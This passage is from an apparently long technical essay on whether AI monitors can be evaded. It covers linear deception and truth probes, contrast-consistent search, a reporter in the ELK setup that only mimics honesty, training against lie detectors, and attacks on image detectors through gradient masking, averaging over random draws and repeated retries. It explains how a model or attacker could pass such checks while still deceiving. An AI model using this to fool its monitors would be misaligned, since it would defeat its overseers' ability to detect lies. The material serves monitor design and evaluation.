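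Jδ = 0 may have no nonzero solution, because a language model scores every possible next token, often more than 100,000 of them, so the rows of J could span the whole activation space. But the adversary only needs the harmful action to stay the same. If the model is choosing between "True" and "False", only the gap between two scores matters, and J has a single row. A long intrusion involves many choices, each adding rows to J, which should leave the adversary less freedom in choosing δ. The effects of large shifts are also harder to predict, because Jδ only approximates the change in the scores.

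High accuracy doesn't show how close w is to the span. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that researchers can train a successful probe on activations that have no causal connection to the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that later layers may never use the property that a probe reads.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a truth probe uses in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with what influences the model's answers. They told the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. Using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler features, they ranked 16,384 features by their weight in the probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's choice. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would give fewer than one.

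They then removed features that ranked high only for the probe, which changed its reading by 24% and flipped 6% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high on both lists changed the reading by only 5% but flipped 13% of the answers. On statements not used for the rankings, the gap in flipped answers was narrower (8.5% against 12.2%). So this probe's reading could change a lot with little effect on the answers, although the two weren't independent. The experiment covers one-word answers from one model, and a probe on a long task might be more closely tied to what the model does.

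Some probes have no measurable connection to behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes probes for capitulation, in which a model gives up its answer. In each of three models, the experimenters removed the direction that the probe had found. Removal changed nothing for the two weaker probes, which had quality scores of 0.632 and 0.710, even though the 0.632 score was statistically significant. For the third probe, which scored 0.778, removal reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points.

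An adversary has to shift the activations further to pass several probes than to pass one. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model, by repeatedly finding one and removing it. Suppose a monitor used 100 probes at right angles to one another, each with a weight vector of length 2 and a score 3 above its threshold. Passing one probe would take a shift of 3 / 2 = 1.5, and passing all of them would take √100 × 1.5 = 15. But an activation vector has thousands of dimensions, so 100 conditions would still leave most directions free.

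### Finding an input that produces the shift

An outsider can't add δ to the activations directly, so they have to find an input that moves them. With images, attackers can adjust pixels gradually, and some have copied a real image's internal activations almost exactly. Text is harder to adjust because the smallest possible change is one token.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that prompts alone cannot produce some internal states. They studied steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs. There are finitely many prompts of limited length, so the activations they produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and a steered state almost surely matches none of them. Searches for matching prompts on three models also failed.

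The theorem protects a monitor less than it may seem to, because it concerns exact matches of thousands of numbers, while a linear probe checks whether one number is below a threshold. Harmless prompts routinely produce values below it, but the attacker has to find a prompt that does this and still causes the harm. Adaptive attackers have evaded activation monitors on language models, and Kramár and colleagues write that their own techniques don't significantly reduce the success of such attacks.

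### Finding beliefs through consistency

The probes described so far learn from labelled examples, which nobody can supply for questions that people can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a model's beliefs by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and answers it both ways, "Yes" and "No". It subtracts the average activations for each answer, so that the probe can't simply detect which word is there. The probe then turns the activations into two probabilities, p⁺ that "Yes" is true and p⁻ that "No" is true. Training picks the weights that minimise the average over all questions of

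(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents a probe from minimizing the loss by outputting 0.5 for every input. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, it is 0.25.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by placing wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most of the other models were not misled, so the evidence that CCS can find the right answer when a model gives a false one comes mainly from one model.

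Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't pick out beliefs. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Let v be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not, and set p⁺ = v and p⁻ = 1 − v. The loss is then

(v − (1 − (1 − v)))² + min(v, 1 − v)² = 0.

So every pattern of answers can reach the lowest possible loss. With 20 questions there are 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million, and the loss doesn't distinguish the true one from the others. A second theorem shows that a probe that isn't fully certain can also be changed to give any other pattern of answers at the same loss, provided the loss treats the two statements symmetrically (the original loss has a slight bias).

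These theorems show that such probes exist, but a linear probe might be unable to express them and training might not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, several of them on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of questions about film reviews, the CCS probes' accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to 50%, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly. When the text instead gave the opinion of Alice, supposedly an expert whom everyone copies, the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion.

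Alice is the more worrying case for a monitor because a character's opinions can be as consistent as the model's own beliefs. A model playing a role may therefore pass the check without any change to its activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) traces the problem to CCS's assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

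### A reporter that only looks consistent

Stricter checks could compare many answers with each other. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed how a dishonest system might pass such checks. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One model, the predictor, predicts the results of a series of actions and what the camera will show. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

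An honest reporter translates what the predictor has computed, while a *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from the video. The two agree whenever people can tell what happened, so ordinary training examples don't distinguish them. They disagree when a thief fakes the camera's picture well enough to fool people.

Comparing answers across many inputs might expose the simulator. Suppose an innocent-looking step raises the chance of camera tampering to 49%, while the chance that the vault really saves the diamond stays at 1%. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. People don't know about the effect, and consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely explanations. The simulator therefore reports tampering and a safe diamond 25% of the time each, but almost never together. If the two events were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The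 honest reporter's answers don't show this pattern, so a check could penalise answers that do.

But a reporter could find these patterns in its own answers and adjust the answers to remove them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu suspect that a strategy like this always exists, since otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. The checks' success therefore depends on whether cheating takes more computation than honesty. To adjust its answers in the right direction, the reporter has to learn where people's expectations are wrong, and running the full predictor many times to find out could take a lot of computation.

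In one proposed shortcut, the reporter uses a model of the world only twice the size of a person's. If the predictor's model is a trillion times the size of a person's, the reporter could find many of the errors this way with almost no extra computation.

This is probably the weakest step in Christiano, Cotra and Xu's argument, because a model that small would miss any tampering that only the full predictor can represent, so traces of it would remain for a check to find. They call their case "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check might still make honesty the easier option.

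Other researchers proposed ways to make cheating harder. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports on 197 proposals and gives a counterexample to each main family. One family requires small changes in the world to produce small changes in the answers. A human simulator fails this test when tampering becomes just too fast for the camera to catch, because its answer flips. But an honest reporter could fail it too, because the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect.

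Another family of methods rewards reporters whose answers help a second AI with some task. A dishonest reporter could encode useful information in its wording, or in answers that people can't check. Consistency requirements make such a code harder to compute, though the reporter might still use details that the camera doesn't determine. The Alignment Research Center treats this possibility as a further pessimistic assumption about the world, so the requirements make cheating harder in some cases.

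For practical use, Christiano, Cotra and Xu suggest training many different reporters and treating an action as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A human simulator wouldn't report tampering that people can't see, so a lone alarm probably comes from a more honest reporter. This rule also produces more false alarms. If 20 reporters each raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, about 18% of harmless actions would set off at least one.

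### Rewarding a model for passing

A training process that penalises alarms can act as an adversary, as described earlier. With a linear probe, suppose it minimises

(loss on the task) + λ · max(0, w·h + b − τ),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty falls just as much if h moves against w while the lies continue as it does if the lies stop. If lying also improves performance on the task, the total favours a model that lies and passes.

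An outsider has to find a special input, but training changes the weights themselves. It can also change the layers after the probe so that the output depends on different directions. The 1.5 / sin θ requirement therefore applies to a finished model and gives no lasting protection during training, even if w starts inside the span.

How strongly training pushes against the probe depends on how developers use its output. With the penalty above, every update follows the probe's gradient, which points along w. If an alarm only lowers a reward, training has to find what passes by trial and error. Using the probe only to choose among finished models applies much less pressure, since picking one of 1,000 models conveys at most about 10 bits of information.

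Training a model against a probe can also make the model honest instead of evasive. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Cundy and Gleave titled *Preference learning with lie detectors can induce honesty or evasion*. Both outcomes reduce the number of alarms, so developers can't use the probe they trained against to tell which one they got.

Rewarding a model for lying is different from rewarding it for passing a probe, and may leave the truth easy to read from its activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a model that learned through rewards to give false answers in certain contexts. A truth probe fitted only on contexts where the model answered honestly had an AUC near zero at the final layer, so it ranked almost everything backwards. In the probe's training data, the true answer always matched the model's answer, and the probe apparently learned to read the model's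 answer. A monitor that compared this probe with the output would have found agreement on nearly every lie. A probe fitted on both honest and deceptive contexts reached an AUC of 1.000 on the same model.

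## Do secrecy, randomness or training on attacks raise the cost?

The truth probe worked once it was fitted on lies as well. Designers of image monitors have tried a similar remedy, in which they attack their own monitor, train it on the attacks that get through, and repeat. They have also made the monitor's check partly random or kept part of it secret. All three remedies are meant to make the invariant harder for an attacker to satisfy, and measurements now suggest how much harder.

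### Training the monitor on attacks against it

The clearest figures for training come from Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*. They leave an image classifier as it is and add a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. The verifier then trains as follows:

1. Take a training image x with true label y, and pick a wrong label r.
2. Search for an altered image, with no pixel value more than 8/255 from the original, that the classifier labels r and the verifier fails to recognise as y.
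3. Adjust the verifier so that it gives the altered image the label y, while still matching the classifier's probabilities on unaltered images.

The search in step 2 minimises

(classifier's loss for r) − (verifier's loss for y) + 0.05 · G,

where a network's loss for a label is small when it gives that label confidently. G is small when the classifier's activations look like those of a genuine member of class r. The attacks change as the verifier improves, because each search runs against its current version.

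In use, the classifier picks a label, the verifier gives that label a probability p, and the monitor's score is 1 − p. If the classifier labels a truck as a frog and the verifier gives "frog" a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each label so that the monitor flags about 5% of ordinary images.

They compared the verifier with four detectors that use fixed scores or ordinary training. One looks at the classifier's confidence in its chosen label, and another at its energy, a single number computed from all the logits. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the activations lie from the average for a class, scaled by how much they normally vary. The last is a small classifier trained on activations. Each detector faced an informed attack on its own score, with the same limit of 8/255. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

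| Detector | AUC | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verifier | 0.791 | 57% |
| Activation classifier | 0.030 | 98% |
| Energy | 0.019 | 99% |
| Confidence | 0.027 | 99% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.006 | 100% |

Training on attacks accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the bypass rate. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left out this training, the rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8%. The term G, which gives the "signature-guided" method its name, didn't help against attackers. Removing it lowered the bypass rate to 51% but made the verifier less accurate on ordinary images.

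A bypass rate of 57% is a large improvement on 99%, but it is a small obstacle for an attacker who has a copy of the monitor and can use any of several images. The attacks fooled the classifier at least 96% of the time, so few attempts fail for that reason. If images pass or fail independently, the attacker needs about 1.75 images per success on average, and at least one of three will pass 92% of the time. An attacker who needs one particular image to pass has a harder task, because repeated attempts on it may keep failing.

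The verifier also does much worse against a different measure of distortion. With an L2 limit of 3.0 in place of the limit on each pixel value, the bypass rate was 96% on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. This attack had more room, however. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces an L2 distortion of

√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74,

so a limit of 3.0 allowed nearly twice as much. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, the same L2 attack had a bypass rate of only 38%. At their full size of 96 by 96 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 would already give an L2 distortion of 5.2. If the experiment used them at that size, the L2 limit was the stricter of the two. It is therefore unclear whether the verifier fails against a new kind of change or just against a bigger one.

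Robustness also made the verifier less accurate. It labels 85.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 93.0% for the classifier. The system still uses the classifier's labels, so this doesn't directly cause mistakes, but it limits how strict the monitor can be. In a balanced sample where the classifier scored 93.4%, there must have been at least 7.7% of images that the classifier got right and the verifier got wrong. The monitor flagged only 5.55% of ordinary images, so at least 2% passed even though the two networks gave them different labels. An attacker can use the same tolerance. When false positives were limited to 1%, the monitor caught 22% of attacks.

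### Were the attacks strong enough?

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tried three attacks with the limit of 8/255, and the bypass rates were almost identical (57.1% to 57.5%), even though the verifier was not trained on two of them. The three attacks are closely related, so the similar rates are only weak evidence that the verifier learned something general. None was the selective or orthogonal attack that had beaten four earlier detectors, so 57% is best read as the minimum a good attacker would achieve.

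An attack can fail because no suitable image exists, or because the monitor's gradient doesn't lead the search to one. The second problem is called *gradient masking*. A designer can cause it on purpose, for example by rounding pixel values, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Training can cause it by accident. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

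Their usual method for rounding and similar operations was to run the real operation forward but pretend, when working out the gradient, that it had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to follow. They also list five signs that a defence has masked its gradients:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.
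- Attacks sometimes fail even with no limit on distortion.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images where the gradient search finds none.
- Raising the limit on distortion doesn't raise the success rate.

An attacker with more steps, more knowledge or more freedom to change the input can always copy a weaker attacker. If the stronger attack does worse, its search missed an attack at least as good as the weaker one.

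Two of these signs appear in recent tests of detectors. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) trained six detectors on the orthogonal attack and reported much better results than the verifier's. With changes of up to 16/255 and 5% false positives, the average success rate of informed attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 84% before the training to 1% after it.

The orthogonal and selective attacks were a good choice because they avoid having to weight two goals. But Lapid and colleagues used the same two attacks to test detectors trained on one of them. Success rates also generally fell as the distortion limit rose, and reached 17% at smaller limits. An attacker who may change pixels by up to 16/255 may also change them by less, so the true success rate against the weakest detector at that limit must be at least 17%.

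Lapid and colleagues found that the attacker's loss now levelled off orders of magnitude higher than before, and took this as a sign of robustness. A masked gradient could produce the same plateau by stalling the attacker's search. Their step size of 0.03 may also have contributed, because it is almost half of the 16/255 limit and makes the search coarse.

Tramèr's reduction gives another reason to doubt the reported error rates. They imply a detector that handles about 87% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under changes of up to 16/255, and therefore a classifier that does so at 8/255, where the record is 75%. By the same calculation, the verifier in *Learning to Verify* handles about 30% at 8/255, which is plausible.

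*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes another detector, which reads activations from four stages of a classifier and learns how they normally relate. The detector was trained only on attacks against the classifier, and the paper reports an average AUC of 0.877 under attacks that also targeted the detector. However, a one-step attack lowered the AUC to 0.836, while a 100-step attack lowered it only to 0.912. The attacks also gave equal, fixed weights to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, which can easily waste distortion.

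The ablation in *Learning to Verify* gives more reason to doubt *GraphRectify*'s AUC of 0.877, because the AUC of a verifier without adaptive training fell to 0.01 under informed attack. The two designs differ, so the comparison is loose, but a better attack would probably lower *GraphRectify*'s AUC considerably. *GraphRectify* itself calls for stronger adaptive tests.

A third paper by the same pair, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), builds a detector from a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The detector scores each image against 70 general phrases and checks whether the pattern of scores changes when it shifts or blurs the image slightly. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was about 0.99 or higher against ordinary attacks and between 0.77 and 0.82 against attacks that targeted the detector. The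 paper gives few details of the targeted attacks, so it's hard to tell how much further the AUC could fall.

### Averaging over random choices

A randomised monitor runs a slightly different check each time. It might resize the image by a random amount, add noise, or switch off random units in a network. An attacker who follows the gradient from a single run is optimising against a check that the monitor will probably never repeat.

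The standard answer is *expectation over transformation*, which Athalye and colleagues used on the randomised defences in their study. If t is the monitor's random choice and ℓ the attacker's loss, the attack minimises the average of ℓ(t(x′)) over all the choices the monitor might make. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ E[ℓ(t(x′))] = E[∇ℓ(t(x′))].

At each step, the attacker therefore runs the monitor k times with fresh random numbers, averages the k gradients, and moves the image accordingly.

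Averaging works because random errors tend to cancel. Suppose the true gradient for a pixel is 1, and randomness adds an error with a standard deviation of 3. An attacker who uses one run moves the pixel in the wrong direction 37% of the time. Averaging 10 runs reduces the standard deviation to 3/√10 ≈ 0.95 and the share of wrong moves to 15%. With 100 runs, the share is below 0.1%. Even 10 runs are often enough, because errors at one step can cancel those at the next.

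Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that drops random neurons. With ten runs per step, they cut its accuracy to 0% using changes of up to 0.031. They also attacked a defence that resizes each image at random and adds a random border. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many more random settings as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues cut its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

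On these figures, randomness multiplies the attacker's computation by about ten. Athalye and colleagues refuse to count this as security. They write that if attacking one defence takes a second and attacking an equally robust one takes ten, the robustness has not increased. That is reasonable for images, where an attack takes seconds or minutes, but it would be less so if the attacker had to pay for every query or risked discovery with each one.

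Even if the attacker averages over random draws, the monitor will draw new random numbers when the finished image arrives, so the image has to work for draws the attacker has never seen. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of defences that use image-generating models, argues that this makes expectation over transformation a transfer attack. When the experimenters fixed the random numbers and attacked, then fixed them differently and attacked again, the two sets of changes to the image had an average correlation of only 0.08. Changes made for one draw also did about as poorly on another as earlier attacks had done on the fully random defence.

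The attacker therefore needs a single change that works against most of the random draws, which usually requires more distortion, as it did with the dropout detector.

Randomness can also make a weak defence look strong. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes attacks on a heavily randomised classifier. The direct attack averaged over 100 draws per step, ten times as many as Athalye and colleagues had needed, and still had trouble converging because of masked gradients. An attack built on a simpler version of the model and then transferred to the real one did better. Someone who had tried only the direct attack would have overestimated the defence.

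Random checks are weaker still if the attacker can try again. If an image passes 10% of the time and each attempt uses fresh random numbers, the chance that it passes at least once in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

Reusing the same random numbers whenever a monitor sees the same image doesn't prevent retries, because a tiny change to the image produces a new draw. The monitor has to penalize failed attempts in some other way, for example by suspending the account.

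### Testing queries in batches

Repeated attempts can also help the defender. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of incoming images could come from the same source as a set of ordinary ones. It measures how widely the classifier's features (its activations near the output) spread across the batch, and how each image's features vary when the test adds random noise to the image. A statistical procedure combines the two measurements and keeps the false-positive rate at about 5% per batch.

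Against an attack that ignored the test, the spread alone detected every batch of 10 adversarial CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the share of batches detected when the attack, with a limit of 4/255, also tried to keep the measurement normal:

| Measurement | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| Response to noise | 39% | 71% | 91% |
| Both combined | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

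Differences too small to identify one image as adversarial add up over many images. The combined test has a large advantage, but part of it may come from the attack used. The attack has to balance three goals, fooling the classifier and keeping each of two measurements normal, and Zhou and colleagues used variants of the usual gradient attack to do this. Still, the single measurements also become more reliable with larger batches.

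An attacker can respond by sending fewer adversarial images among more harmless ones. In batches of 50, the combined test detected 90% of batches when two fifths of the images were adversarial and 35% when one fifth were, although these attacks were not designed to evade the test. Diluting the batches mostly slows the attacker down. That would hinder someone who wants thousands of images to pass within a week, but an attacker who needs only one success could hide it among hundreds of ordinary queries.

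### A hidden method or a secret key

Hiding how a monitor works adds little security, as Kerckhoffs' rule suggests. If a company secretly picks one of ten published detectors, an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of guessing which, so the secret contains log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The attacker can also build all ten and look for an input that passes every one. Hiding only the trained parameters does not help much either, since attacks developed on a stand-in often work on the real monitor.

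A cryptographic key is a far better secret. The best published methods for forging a signature in Ed25519, a widely used scheme, take on the order of 2¹²⁸ steps on an ordinary computer.

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) compares statistical monitoring with a signature on the same problem. Many companies let a language model look things up in a store of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent passages of text. Someone who can write to the store might hide data by altering those numbers. Wanger trained two standard anomaly detectors on unaltered embeddings. When attackers did not try to evade the detectors, at least one detector reached an AUC of 0.85 or more for most kinds of alteration that noticeably changed an embedding's direction. One kind of alteration preserved the statistics that the detectors relied on, and they detected small amounts of it about as well as chance. Each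 detector's AUC fell to nearly zero when the attacker had full access to it and tried to evade it.

Wanger therefore recommends the detectors only as a first filter and proposes a signature scheme, VectorPin, as the lasting defence. It works like this:

1. As soon as the model has produced an embedding, the service that runs the model computes a hash of the source text and another of the embedding's exact bytes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if any part of the data changes.
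2. The service puts both hashes in a record with the model's name and the time, and signs the record with its private key.
3. Before anyone uses the embedding, a verifier recomputes the hashes and compares them with the record. It also checks the signature with the matching public key.

If someone changes even the last digit of one number, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. The attacker can't hide the change by copying the old record, which contains the old hash, and needs the key to sign a new one. Even full knowledge of the method doesn't help, because there is no threshold to stay under and no gradient to follow. Wanger points out that this follows from the design of the scheme and is not an experimental result.

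Because the check is exact, it rejects innocent changes, such as a conversion to less precise numbers, as well as sabotage. The company therefore has to sign again after every legitimate change. Wanger suggests taking any embedding that fails the check out of use until the company has regenerated it from the source.

A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed this record, and that the embedding and text are the ones it describes. In other words, it proves origin and integrity. It doesn't prove that the text is true or the embedding harmless, or that the signer had any reason to approve them. Wanger lists four attacks that the scheme misses:

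- Someone steals the private key and signs altered embeddings with it.
- Someone who controls the signing service has it sign a malicious embedding in the first place.
- Someone alters the document before the model reads it. The model then produces an accurate embedding of the altered text, and the service signs it.
- Someone copies an embedding, with its text and signed record, to a place in the store where it doesn't belong.

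The last is simple to fix by including the entry's identity in the signed record. For document tampering, Wanger recommends also signing the earlier steps, from fetching the document onward, to show who handled it and whether it changed on the way. Somebody still has to decide whether to trust the original document.

The company that pays invoices could likewise require every supplier to sign them. An outsider then could not change the account number on a genuine invoice, however well they understood the monitor, but a dishonest supplier could still sign an invoice for work it never did. The company could also have a trusted service sign the agent's plan so that nobody could alter it between planning and payment. The signature would still be valid if the plan already contained the step "send a backup of the customer list to the archive".
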